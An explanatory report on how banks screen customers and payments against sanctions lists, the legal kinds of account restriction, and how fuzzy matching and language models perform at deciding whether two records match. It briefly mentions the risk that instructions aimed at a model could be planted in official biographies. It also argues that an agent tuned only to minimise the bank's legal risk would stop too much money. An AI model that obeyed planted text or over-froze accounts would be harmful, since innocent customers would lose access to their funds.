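# How AI agents in banks should handle account freezes and sanctions screening

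## What banks check and what they can do to an account

Banks must withhold funds and services from anyone a government has placed under financial sanctions, and they must watch everyone else's accounts for signs of crime. They enforce sanctions through screening, in which software compares the names of customers, and of the people and companies at either end of a payment, with sanctions lists. These are official lists of people, companies and vessels whose assets a bank must freeze or with whom it may deal only within limits. Banks look for signs of crime through transaction monitoring, which means searching account activity for patterns that suggest money laundering or another crime.

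Both kinds of search produce alerts, which are only possible matches or suspicious patterns that somebody has to investigate. Nearly all sanctions alerts concern innocent people whose names resemble one on a list. A bank may break the law if it lets a prohibited payment through, but stopping a legitimate one may leave a customer unable to pay the rent.

For a long time, software searched for possible sanctions matches and people decided what to do about them. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, write that high payment volumes generally force banks to automate screening. Language models now make some of the decisions too. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, cites production systems in which they process identity documents and screen customers' names. An AI agent, a system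 built on a language model that takes actions itself, can also close the alert or stop the money from moving. How it should do that depends on what a bank may lawfully do to an account.

### Who writes the lists, and how fast a bank must act

Someone subject to a freeze is called a designated person. The UN Security Council designates people and groups under its own sanctions, and member states must implement those designations in national law. In the US, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List) and several other lists that carry different prohibitions. The Council of the EU decides on the EU's designations, and the European Commission publishes them in a consolidated list. In the UK, the Foreign Office publishes the UK Sanctions List, and the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation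 (OFSI) enforces financial sanctions.

These lists overlap only partly. Huyut downloaded the UK and EU lists on 4 November 2026 and kept the people with a date of birth and a name in Latin script, 3,330 from the UK list and 3,773 from the EU list. After linking entries that shared a name and a birth date, Huyut counted 5,296 different people, most of whom were on only one of the two lists. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because entries that spelled the same person's name differently would not have been linked. A bank therefore has to know which list a name is on and whether it is still there.

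A freeze also applies to some companies that are not on any sanctions list, so name screening alone will not find them. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, it covers any company in which blocked persons together own half or more. According to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, UK freezes cover entities that a designated person owns or controls, directly or indirectly.

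The demand for speed comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendations 6 and 7, countries should freeze "without delay" the assets of people designated under Security Council resolutions on terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. FATF's glossary defines the phrase as, ideally, within hours of a UN designation. The Recommendations bind governments, which apply them to banks through national law. Huyut notes that Türkiye, for example, used the same words in its Laws 6415 and 7262. Banks therefore need to load list changes as soon as they appear and screen all existing customers again, because a newly designated person may already have an account. They also need to freeze accounts without warning customers, who could otherwise move the money first.

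But the duty to freeze applies to designated persons, and a bank with an alert does not yet know whether it has found one. If the name is common and the list entry has few details, the bank may have to request documents and take several days to find out. The duty to act "without delay" does not require a bank to freeze everyone with a similar name. Banks therefore use a hold, which is a short stop on a payment or account while someone checks.

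A payment may be lawful even when the name is a true match. In June 2026 FATF (2026) changed Recommendation 6 so that freezes do not block the funds, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs, in line with an exemption already in Security Council resolutions. Most sanctions programmes have similar licences and exemptions, and a reviewer who checks only the name will miss them.

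### A customer, from alert to outcome

When someone opens an account, the software scores how closely the name resembles each name on the lists and raises an alert if a score is above a threshold the bank has set. A level-1 analyst then compares the customer's record with the list entry and applies a written policy.

The 291-word policy in Huyut's experiment is a fair example of its kind. An analyst may clear an alert (close it as not a true match) only on clear evidence that the customer is somebody else. A date of birth that conflicts with every date on the sanctions entry is enough, but a transposed day and month or a year off by one does not count as a conflict. A name that differs from every listed name and alias is also enough, but a variant spelling, changed word order or dropped middle name does not count as a difference. A difference in nationality alone is not enough. The analyst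 sends all other alerts to level 2, where investigators have more time and can ask for a passport or company papers, read news reports and look at related accounts. They then either clear the alert or treat the customer as a designated person, freeze the funds and report to the authorities.

OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, the notice of a £160,000 penalty against Bank of Scotland, describes a 2023 case that went wrong at nearly every one of these points. On 6 February 2023, a person whom the UK had designated at the end of 2020 opened a current account at Halifax, a trading division of the bank, using a British passport. Compared with the official list, the forename on the passport had one letter changed and one added, the surname had one letter changed, and the middle name was missing. Such changes are common in transliteration from Russian, but the screening software did not match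 the two versions of the name and raised no sanctions alert.

The bank's check for politically exposed persons did flag the customer. These are people in prominent public roles and those close to them, who are lawful customers but call for extra care. The commercial list the bank had bought for this check included the passport spelling of the customer's name, which triggered an alert on 7 February. A reviewer took up the alert on 20 February, searched the news and found that the customer was under sanctions, but mistakenly recorded that both the UK and the EU had removed the person from their lists, when only the EU had. Staff had no written instruction to escalate every possible sanctions connection to a specialist team, and nobody escalated this one. The account stayed open until 24 February, when an investigation of a related account revealed the customer's identity.

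In those eighteen days the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, of which £76,000 came in and £1,383.39 went out. Of the incoming money, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, after a member of staff had the customer's identity on screen. The software failed first, but nearly all the money moved after a human misreading that checking the current UK list entry would probably have corrected. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) says that "automation is not a safety net" and that front-line staff need to know when to escalate, whom to contact and how.

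### A payment, from alert to outcome

Banks have less time to check payments. Suppose a furniture importer in Ohio wires $18,000 to a supplier in Istanbul, and the bank's software stops the payment because the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list. OFAC rewrote its advice for this situation on 9 September 2026.

The reviewer first checks which list produced the alert. Screening products combine OFAC's lists with others, such as the FBI's Most Wanted list or the software vendor's own, and a hit on one of the other lists is not an OFAC match. If the alert concerns a country, a government or an unlisted company with blocked owners, OFAC suggests consulting a supervisor or the compliance department before doing anything. If it concerns a listed name, the reviewer compares the whole entry with everything known about the supplier, including birth date or registration number, address,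 nationality and aliases. Some alerts can be ruled out immediately, for example because the listed name belongs to a ship. A matching address alone is weak evidence, because many businesses may be registered there. If details are missing, the reviewer asks the parties for documents. If the bank can then reasonably determine that the match is not valid, it may process the payment.

If several details agree and nothing rules the match out, the reviewer checks whether a licence or exemption covers the payment. If none does, the bank must block or reject it. The bank blocks the payment (the US term for freezing it) when a blocked person has an interest in the money. It rejects the payment when the law forbids it but no blocked person is involved, for instance because the trade is connected to a sanctioned region.

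The importer gets the $18,000 back if the bank rejects the transfer, but not if the bank blocks it, even though the importer did nothing wrong. The bank must move blocked money to a separate interest-bearing account and allow only debits that OFAC authorises, as set out in OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002, last updated in October 2026). In either case, the bank reports to OFAC within ten business days.

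The 2026 rewrite also changed who decides whether a match is real. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) recommended that a bank without an exact match or inside information talk to OFAC before blocking anything. The earlier version of the step-by-step advice also told banks to call a hotline when several details agreed. OFAC now states that it does not confirm potential matches or false positives, which are alerts about innocent people or payments, and leaves the decision to the bank's risk-based judgement. An AI agent in a US bank can hand an uncertain match to a person, but that person can no longer count on the government to settle it.

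### Suspicion without a list

Transaction monitoring uses rules and statistical models to find suspicious patterns in the data, rather than matches against a list. Examples include cash deposits that each stay just below a reporting threshold, or money that arrives and leaves within the hour. The alerts go through the same two levels of review, but here the reviewer usually knows who the customer is and has to work out whether the activity has an innocent explanation, which the bank's records often cannot show.

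If suspicion remains, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report with the state's financial intelligence unit, which is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the US and part of the National Crime Agency in the UK. The threshold for reporting is low, and English courts take suspicion to mean a possibility that is more than fanciful. A report is therefore not proof that the customer did anything wrong.

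A US report does not by itself stop any money. A UK report can lead to a stop, because a bank that carries out a transaction it suspects may commit a money-laundering offence. The bank therefore asks the Agency for consent and holds the funds while it waits. If the Agency does not reply within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the Agency refuses, a 31-day moratorium begins, which a court can extend by up to 186 more days. *Account-holders grapple with effects of suspicious activity reporting* puts the longest possible stop at 226 days, the total of these periods when the seven working days span nine calendar days.

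During this time the bank may be unable to tell the customer why the money is stuck, because doing so could be tipping off, which means revealing that a report or a related investigation exists. In the UK, tipping off is a crime if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction.

The authorities can also ask a court to freeze an account. In England and Wales, a magistrates' court can make an account freezing order if the account holds at least £1,000 and there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or is intended for use in it. Laidlaw and Scott (2026), two lawyers who write from the defence side, describe a Ukrainian client who fled Kharkiv and paid large amounts of cash into two British accounts, sometimes several times in a day. In early 2024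 the tax authority, HMRC, obtained an order freezing several hundred thousand pounds. The client then produced documents showing that the money was family savings, which he and his parents had carried out through Poland for fear of losing them, and HMRC asked the court to set the order aside.

This is one success that defence lawyers chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such orders freeze clean money. Still, Laidlaw and Scott concede that the banking activity alone may have given HMRC reasonable grounds for suspicion. Further analysis of the deposits would not have shown that the money was clean, which required documents from the customer.

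### Why an honest mistake can still be a breach

Sanctions screening also differs from monitoring because civil liability for a sanctions breach can be strict, meaning that it does not depend on what the bank knew or intended. Section 146 of the UK's Policing and Crime Act 2017 lets the Treasury fine anyone who, on the balance of probabilities, has breached a financial sanction. Since a 2022 amendment, the Treasury must ignore any requirement that the person knew or suspected something. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) dates strict liability from 15 June 2022 and describes recent penalties in which payments to the same recipient before that date did not count as breaches. The criminal offence still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect, and carries up to seven years in prison.

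US civil enforcement is similar. Standard Club, a ship insurer, tells its members that they can be liable regardless of knowledge or fault. National Law Review says that the quality of a firm's controls and records, and how seriously it fixes the failure, often determine how much a case costs.

One argument for strict liability is that a freeze is meant to deny someone resources, and a payment defeats that purpose whether or not the bank understood what it was doing. A test of knowledge would also favour the bank that checks least, since it would know least. However, strict liability may penalise a careful bank for an error that no reasonable check would have caught. Discretion over penalties reduces this problem somewhat. WilmerHale sees signs that OFSI tolerates isolated failures at the moment of designation if they do not point to wider weaknesses. Bank of Scotland's penalty would have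 been £320,000, about four times the value of the payments, had the bank not reported itself. The legal maximum was £1 million, or half the value of the funds for larger breaches. According to Akin's *UK OFSI updates enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, OFSI announced in January 2026 that it would raise this to £2 million or the whole value of the breach, whichever is greater.

Banks face no equivalent penalty for stopping the wrong customer's money, and both countries give them some legal protection when they withhold funds in an honest attempt to comply with sanctions. A bank that considers only its own legal risk will therefore stop too much money, and so will an agent tuned to minimise that risk.

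### Seven restrictions that look alike

To a customer whose card has just failed, most of the following are simply "a frozen account". In law they have little in common.

| Restriction | Who decides | Standard of proof | How long it lasts | Is the customer told? | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions freeze | The government designates; the bank identifies its customer as that person | UK government: reasonable grounds to suspect. US government: reason to believe. Bank: identity, on all available information | No end date | Not beforehand; the list is public and the bank may explain | Delisting or a licence; after mistaken identity, the bank releases the funds |
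| Rejected payment | The bank, applying sanctions law | The law forbids the payment; in the US, no blocked person has an interest in it | One payment; the money goes back | Usually | A licence, or a new payment that is lawful |
| Fraud hold | The bank | UK: reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. US, for deposited cheques: reasonable cause to doubt that the cheque will clear | UK: up to four business days from the payment order. US: usually five extra business days | Yes, with reasons, unless the law forbids it | The bank releases or refuses the payment |
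| Hold after a suspicious activity report | UK: the bank, then the National Crime Agency, then a court. US: no statutory hold | Suspicion; for an extension, a diligent investigation that needs more time | UK: up to 226 days on Given's count | Not at first; often once the case reaches court | Consent, expiry, or a court's refusal to extend |
| Court-ordered freeze | UK: a magistrates' court. US: a federal judge, by seizure warrant | UK: reasonable grounds to suspect. US: probable cause | UK: up to two years. US: until the forfeiture case ends | Usually only afterwards | UK: application to vary or discharge. US: a claim to the property |
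| Freeze under an emergency order | The government, by order; banks find the people it names or describes | Whatever the order or its parent law sets. UK Treasury orders: reasonable belief in a threat to the economy, or to life or property | UK: 28 days unless Parliament approves, two years at most. US: until the president ends it, with yearly renewal | The order is public; personal notice may never come | Revocation, lapse or a court challenge |
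| Account closure | The bank | None fixed; contract and discrimination law set limits | Permanent | UK: normally 90 days' notice with reasons, for contracts made since 28 April 2026. US: depends on the account agreement | A complaint; in the UK, then the Financial Ombudsman Service |

The bank's role depends on why the account is being restricted. In a sanctions freeze, the bank is responsible only for establishing identity and ownership, and has no say in whether the person deserves to be on the list. A fraud hold is based entirely on the bank's own suspicion. When a court has made the order, the bank checks that the document is genuine and finds the account. An emergency order that describes people by their conduct is the oddest case, because the bank must work out who did what without police powers, as Canadian banks had to in February 2022.

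If a bank has blocked US property because of mistaken identity or a typing error, OFAC allows it to release the funds itself and file a report, or to apply for a Compliance Release. Only the institution that blocked the property can apply for a Compliance Release, so the customer has to persuade the bank or apply to OFAC for a licence. A bank risks a civil penalty if it releases money in which a blocked person does have an interest, so it has a reason to keep the money blocked while any doubt remains.

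### What an AI agent can do that a scoring model cannot

In Allen and Hatfield's tests, each language model received two company names or two street addresses and gave a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to match. The score changed nothing by itself, so someone in a bank would still have to set the threshold for an alert and decide who reviews it.

An AI agent may respond to an alert by opening the customer's file, fetching the list entry, searching the news, requesting a document and then changing something in the bank's systems. The same language model can serve as an agent or a scoring model, depending on the tools and permissions the bank gives it. The models in Huyut's experiment had features of both. They looked nothing up, since each prompt contained the policy, the customer record and the full list entry, but each returned a decision to clear or escalate, with a reason.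 If a bank let that decision close the alert, the model would have the power to close alerts, which no scoring model has.

A bank may give an agent four powers. The agent can recommend an outcome and set out the evidence, leaving the decision to a person. It can clear the alert, so that the payment goes through or the account stays open. It can place a hold. It can also freeze the funds on the basis that a legal bar applies. This division is based on the different consequences of each act, and US and UK law do not sort permissions this way.

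Strict liability makes clearing an alert one of the riskiest options, even though it leaves the customer alone. At Bank of Scotland, the breach continued because the reviewer decided that no action was needed. Nobody complains about a wrongly cleared alert, as a customer soon would about a wrongly held payment. Banks also often keep what OFAC calls a "false hit list", a record of customers who trigger matches although they are not the people on the sanctions list. If the software suppresses further alerts on those names, one wrong clearance may prevent later alerts on the same customer.

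A hold is easier to reverse, but it needs a legal basis, which determines both the deadline and what the bank may tell the customer. An agent that stops a payment for suspected fraud has a deadline of days and should normally give the customer a reason, but it may have to withhold the reason if the bank is seeking consent from the National Crime Agency. An agent should therefore record the type of every hold when placing it, although no rule explicitly requires this.

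An agent that froze an account would be asserting that the customer is the designated person or that the order covers the account. In the US, the bank has to report that assertion to the government in its own name within ten business days. Under the reporting rule for rejected payments, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the bank must cite the particular regulation, executive order or statute as the legal authority for the action, and "SDN" is not sufficient. An agent that knows only that a name was "on the list" therefore doesn't have enough information to file the report.

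A bank remains liable for how these powers are used, even if it delegates them. OFSI wrote in the Bank of Scotland notice that firms may delegate compliance work to third parties, but that it will assess the conduct of those who do the work as the conduct of the firm in breach. OFSI was referring to parent companies and outside providers, but a bank would be unwise to expect more lenient treatment for an error by its own software.

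## How screening decides that two names match

An AI agent that clears a sanctions alert, or freezes an account because of one, relies on a judgement about who the customer is. A match is the claim that two records, such as a customer file and an entry on a sanctions list, describe the same person, company or vessel, which is either true or false. Similarity between names is a matter of degree, and software can calculate it by comparing their characters, without any information about the people named.

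OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance* distinguishes a "name match" from a "target match" and gives three examples. In the first, a customer shares a name with a Syrian general who commanded troops at the start of the civil war, but the customer is 15 and was born in the UK. In the second, a customer shares a name with a North Korean official, but is a retired teacher with a different date of birth whom the firm has dealt with for ten years. OFSI treats both as name matches only. In the third, a customer's name and date of birth are similar to a designated person's, but the address is different. OFSI treats this as a potential target match because the designated person may be using a new alias to get round the freeze, and it wants the firm to contact it immediately.

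So a detail that differs does not always count against a match. The teacher's birth date does, but a new address does not, because we would expect someone in hiding to move.

### From a name to an alert

Screening software first normalises both names, rewriting them in a standard form to remove trivial differences. Allen and Hatfield converted everything to lower case, removed punctuation and surplus spaces, and replaced common abbreviations, with 17 replacements for organisation names ("ltd" became "limited") and 37 for addresses. Replacing abbreviations can introduce errors. For example, a rule that turns "st" into "street" also turns "St. Mary's Lane" into "street mary's lane". Personal names have fewer regular patterns to standardise, and even lower-casing needs care in Turkish, which has both a dotted and a dotless i.

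The software then narrows the list to a few candidates, because fully comparing every customer with every entry would take too long. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and similar sources into one database. The software indexes short fragments of names along with passport, tax and phone numbers, and compares only records that share some of these. The number of results may also be capped. OpenSanctions' service returns five by default, ranked by score, according to its *Tuning the matching algorithm*. If a list held more than five people with equally similar names, the right one could be left out.

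After the software has scored these candidates and raised its alerts, birth dates, identity numbers and other details still have to be compared. Some products include part of this comparison in the score, but OFAC's free search tool leaves most of it to the user. *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (OFAC, 2021) explains that only the tool's name field uses fuzzy matching (approximate comparison of strings).

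Some of these details are better evidence than others. A national identity number normally stays with a person for life, so two different numbers from one country are strong evidence of two people. Passport numbers change on renewal, so different numbers are only weak evidence of two people, but identical numbers almost certainly belong to the same person. Partial agreement between names is harder to judge. OFAC used to advise that a match was not valid if only one of several names agreed, such as the surname. Since September 2026 it has listed this as one consideration among several.

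### Three ways to measure similarity

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A common way to convert it to a score is:

score = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer string)

Allen and Hatfield's test data include the company name NPC International. Changing it to NVC International, a different company, takes one substitution in 17 characters, for a score of 94. Changing it to "N.P.C. Int'l", which is the same name abbreviated, takes 12 edits, for a score of 29. The measure therefore scores the wrong company far higher than the right one. Normalisation raises the abbreviated name's score to 100 but leaves NVC International's at 94.

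Jaro-Winkler similarity counts the characters that two strings have in common at roughly the same position, then adds a bonus if the strings begin alike. With *m* matching characters, *t* half the number of those that are out of order, and *p* the number of identical opening characters (up to four), the usual formula is:

Jaro = (*m* ÷ length of A + *m* ÷ length of B + (*m* − *t*) ÷ *m*) ÷ 3

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × *p* × (1 − Jaro)

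"Havin" and "Haven" share four of their five letters, which gives a Jaro score of 0.867, and their three identical opening letters raise it to 0.907. "Havin" and "Mavin" also differ by one letter but stay at 0.867 because their first letters differ.

OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* combines Jaro-Winkler with Soundex, which compares names by how they sound. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021, and its *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) recommends that anyone who tested the old version test again.

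Token-set similarity ignores word order. The software splits both names into words and builds three strings: the words the names share, those words plus the rest of one name, and those words plus the rest of the other. It compares each pair of strings and keeps the highest score. If every word of one name occurs in the other, two of the strings are identical and the score is 100. A dropped middle name therefore doesn't lower the score, but a customer recorded only as "Khalid" would also score 100 against every listed name that contains "Khalid".

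Huyut used this measure with a threshold of 85. Suppose a customer is called Abdurrahman Hassan, a Turkish spelling, and the closest name on the sanctions list is Abd al-Rahman Hassan.

1. Normalisation gives "abdurrahman hassan" and "abd al rahman hassan", if the software replaces the hyphen with a space.
2. The only word in common is "hassan". The two longer strings are "hassan abdurrahman", with 18 characters, and "hassan abd al rahman", with 20.
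3. RapidFuzz, the software library Huyut used, counts only insertions and deletions here, and divides by the combined length. Deleting "u" and one "r" and inserting "al" with a space on each side makes six edits, so the score is 100 × (1 − 6 ÷ 38) = 84.2.
4. Comparing "hassan" alone with the two longer strings gives 50 and 46, so 84.2 stands.

The bank gets no alert, but details that have no bearing on whether the customer is the man on the list could have changed that. If the surname were Ibrahim, which is one letter longer, the same six edits would give a score of 100 × (1 − 6 ÷ 40) = 85, and the bank would get an alert. It would also get an alert for Hassan if the software deleted the hyphen without leaving a space, because the score would be 86.5.

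In Huyut's experiment this method found all 200 synthetic customers whose names were spelled exactly as on the list, and all 200 with changed word order or a dropped name. It found only 69 percent of the 200 with Turkish spellings of Arabic names.

Small spelling changes lower a similarity score more when they affect every word. OFSI does not name the algorithm that missed the Bank of Scotland customer, but an invented name with the same kinds of change illustrates the problem. "Dmytriy Morozow" scores 62 on token-set similarity against "Dmitri Ivanovich Morozov", because no word matches exactly and the missing middle name now counts in full. Even if the list left out the middle name, the score would be only 83. OFSI thought the bank might have caught the customer with either software that reconciled the letter changes or a list with more known spellings. It does not require banks to buy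 commercial lists, but it expects banks with greater exposure to sanctions to enrich their lists somehow.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

Match scores and thresholds make sense only for the algorithm they belong to. A score of 85 does not mean an 85 percent chance that two records describe the same person. OpenSanctions recommends a threshold of 0.7 for its current matcher, or up to 0.85 for users with little tolerance for false positives, but 0.5 for one of its older matchers. Smith and colleagues settled on 0.15 for another. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold even for its own search tool, because the right one depends on the facts of the search and the user's assessment of risk.

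Precision and recall are the standard measures of how moving a threshold affects screening. Precision is the share of reported matches that are real, and recall is the share of real matches that the system reports. When Allen and Hatfield raised the threshold from 80 to 95, the fuzzy methods' precision rose and their recall fell sharply. Whether to favor precision or recall depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare real matches are.

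An agent should receive the algorithm's name and the threshold with any score, and a bank that changes its algorithm should set the threshold again. These are recommendations based on the evidence, not existing rules.

### Two men named Khalid Mehmood

Pakistan's list of proscribed persons contains two men called Khalid Mehmood. One has an address in Lahore and a father named Muhammad Khan, and the other has an address in Attock and a father named Haji Muhammad. Their national identity numbers also differ. Smith and colleagues report that RegressionV1, then the production matcher at OpenSanctions, gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1. They call RegressionV1 rule-based, but it is a statistical formula that combines 18 measurements of names, dates, identifiers and other details.

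The two names are identical, so a better measure of string similarity would not help. All the evidence that these are different men is in the other fields, and RegressionV1 gave it too little weight. OpenSanctions has since replaced this matcher with one that lowers the score when details such as country, birth date, gender or address disagree.

A bank's own records also affect whether it can tell such people apart. Suppose an innocent third Khalid Mehmood opens an account. A bank in Karachi that records every customer's national identity number can rule out both entries in seconds. A bank abroad that screens against the same list may have only his name, birth date and current address. Neither entry gives a birth date, and a different address proves little because people move, so that bank has little evidence to rule him out, even though only a common name connects him to the list.

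An agent at that bank should treat his identity as undetermined and ask for the number, since OFAC advises gathering documents when the available details do not settle the question. It should not conclude from 0.98 that he is on the list, or clear him because the name is common.

### Language models as a better measure of similarity

Allen and Hatfield asked whether language models judge similar strings better than the fuzzy methods do. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and compared each with four other strings: an identical one, an unrelated one, a slightly altered version with the same meaning, and a slightly altered version with a different meaning. They used GPT-4o to help write the altered versions, which they then reviewed. They ran all 2,756 comparisons on a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova.

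The strongest fuzzy method tested was a weighted ratio, which selects among several measures based on the lengths of the strings. On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, with the text normalised for the fuzzy method, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and detected 11 percent more matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives and also detected 11 percent more matches.

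Standardising the abbreviations reduced the models' advantage in detection from 40 percent more matches than the average fuzzy method to about 17 percent more. It made little difference to their advantage on false positives, which fits the example of NPC and NVC. The models also gave most close pairs a score near 0 or 100, so moving the threshold hardly changed their results.

They were far slower, however. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, and the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy cases:

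1. If the strings are identical, the score is 100.
2. Otherwise the software calculates the weighted ratio. Below 45, the score is 0; above 98, it is 100.
3. A language model scores everything in between.

The cascade cut the larger models' running time by 45 percent with almost the same accuracy. Using only the fastest large model halved the time again, to about an eighth of a second per comparison. But the researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 by looking at results on the same data, so a bank would have to set its own limits. The first step would also give the two Khalid Mehmoods a score of 100 without using a model. That score would be correct for the names, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from it that the two men are the same person.

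The study's main limit is that it contained no personal names. Allen and Hatfield left them out because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of such names, and judging those was beyond their scope. The organisations and addresses came from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, whereas the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The 92 percent figure is good evidence about company names and addresses in Latin-alphabet languages, but little evidence about the names in the Bank of Scotland case or in Huyut's experiment.

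### Comparing whole records

Smith and colleagues tested more directly whether two records refer to the same entity, using records that include dates, identity numbers and addresses as well as names. Their dataset has 755,540 labelled pairs from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. Staff at OpenSanctions judged about two thirds of the pairs. The rest are pairs of linked records, such as entries for a person's political office, that the system merged automatically when an analyst merged the people or organisations they belonged to.

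The main results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. RegressionV1 scored 91.3 percent and GPT-4o, the best language model, scored 99.0. Because 77 percent of the pairs are true matches, a program that always answered "match" would score 87.0, only 4.3 points below RegressionV1. The different kinds of error are more informative than F1. The error columns below are calculated from the recall figures and error counts in the paper.

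| Method | F1 | Real matches missed | Different entities wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "match" | 87.0% | 0% | 100% |
| RegressionV1 | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

RegressionV1 wrongly merged most of the different entities it was given, partly because OpenSanctions preferred to catch every possible match and let analysts sort them out. But it missed slightly fewer real matches than GPT-4o, although its F1 was almost eight points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 also had a higher F1 than RegressionV1, but missed about fourteen times as many real matches. A higher F1 is therefore not necessarily an improvement for a bank that is liable for every missed match.

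Most of the language models' errors came from failing to recognise the same name across Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic script, or from treating small discrepancies, such as a date one day off, as proof of a different person. The instructions may have encouraged the errors over dates, since Smith and colleagues told the models to look for conflicts and to answer "match" if they found none. That default suits a dataset in which most pairs are real matches, but in a bank, where nearly all alerts concern innocent people, it would produce a match whenever a customer's record held too little information to contradict the list.

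OpenSanctions now uses language models to check candidate pairs that conventional matching finds in its own database. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a setup in which one model proposes a decision, another checks for reasons it might be wrong, and a person takes over if they disagree. Conventional matching scored two records of substitute councillors in Austria at 0.97, but one was in Schlins and the other in Schruns, a different village, and the language model correctly rejected the match. In another case, the reviewing model flagged that two records of a Chinese politician placed him in delegations from different provinces, and the pair went to a person.

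Biographical text made both objections possible, but it can also cause new errors. OpenSanctions has seen models treat it as unlikely that a defence minister could later become prime minister, and it expects someone will eventually plant instructions to a model in an official biography. Its article gives no error rates, so the two cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it succeeds.

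### The same people in another script

In Smith and colleagues' data, only 3.8 percent of the pairs combine a name in Latin script with one in another script, so a model can do badly on them and still have an excellent overall score. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of script in *Same Entity, Different Script*. They collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked language models whether both names belonged to one person. They changed only the script of the names, between Latin and Devanagari, which Hindi and Marathi use.

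With the question in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the pairs in Latin script and 8.5 percent in Devanagari. It rejected more than 98 percent of pairs of different people in either script. Matching a pseudonym to a birth name is harder than spotting two spellings of one name, because the two may look nothing alike, so the low percentages do not predict error rates in screening. The relevant result is the drop between scripts, which also appeared in Malayalam, where the model recognised 5.3 percent of 374 pairs in the native script and 48.8 percent in Latin.

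The model's scores separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs better than its yes-or-no answers did. Given a random pair of each kind in Malayalam script, it scored the same-person pair higher about 92 percent of the time. Most of the failure came from the threshold between yes and no. On 120 Marathi test items, adding a constant to its scores raised the share of same-person pairs it recognised from 6 to 81 percent, while the share of different-person pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 1 to 5 percent. Another small model, Gemma-2-2b, had the opposite bias and accepted about three quarters of the different-person pairs in Devanagari.

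The largest model in the study had 24 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better. Although no existing rule requires it, a bank should still test any model separately on each script its customers use and set a threshold for each, because a single overall threshold can hide a near-total failure in one script.

Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic methods of converting names to Latin letters before matching them. The methods reproduced the customary Latin spelling for fewer than 5 percent of names and did not reliably improve the answers. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) trained a language model for Indian identity records, first to work out the structure of a personal name and then to decide whether two names match. They report high precision.

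Sanctions lists can help too, because many entries include the name in its original script. In Huyut's experiment, 5,090 of the 7,103 UK and EU entries did. Huyut added a second search that used embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers that are similar for related names, even across scripts. This raised the share of customers found from 90.5 to 96 percent for Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names, but only from 69 to 74 percent for Turkish spellings of Arabic ones. About a quarter of the customers in the Arabic group still produced no alert, so an agent that reviews only alerts would never see them.

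## False positives, missed matches and what each costs

Screening software flags some innocent customers and misses some listed ones. As Allen and Hatfield note, fuzzy matching reduces missed matches but flags more innocent customers. To judge that trade-off, a bank needs to know how often each error happens and what its consequences are. Published figures are of limited help because the industry uses one phrase for two different rates.

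### Why nearly all alerts are false

The false positive rate is the number of innocent customers whom the software flags, divided by the number of all innocent customers. The share of false alerts is the same number divided by the number of all flagged customers.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, 20 of whom are on a sanctions list. Its software flags 19 of those 20, along with 0.5 percent of the customers who are not on the list.

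- False alerts: 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- True alerts: 19
- Share of alerts that are true: 19 ÷ 5,019 ≈ 0.4 percent

So the false positive rate is half a percent, but 99.6 percent of the alerts are false. More generally, if *b* is the share of customers who are listed, *r* the share of those whom the software catches, and *f* the false positive rate:

share of true alerts = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

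The answer depends heavily on *b*. If one customer in ten were listed, about 95 percent of the same software's alerts would be true. Huyut's synthetic sample had roughly that mix, with 1,200 listed people among 12,200 customers. Such a sample is sensible for measuring misses, but a bank shouldn't expect the same share of its own alerts to be true.

If a second stage, either a person or a model, then clears 95 percent of the false alerts and wrongly clears 2 percent of the true ones, about 250 innocent people and 18 or 19 listed ones remain flagged. (One of Huyut's three language models came close to these rates.) This is a great improvement, but a bank that froze the accounts of everyone still flagged would freeze about 13 innocent customers for each listed one.

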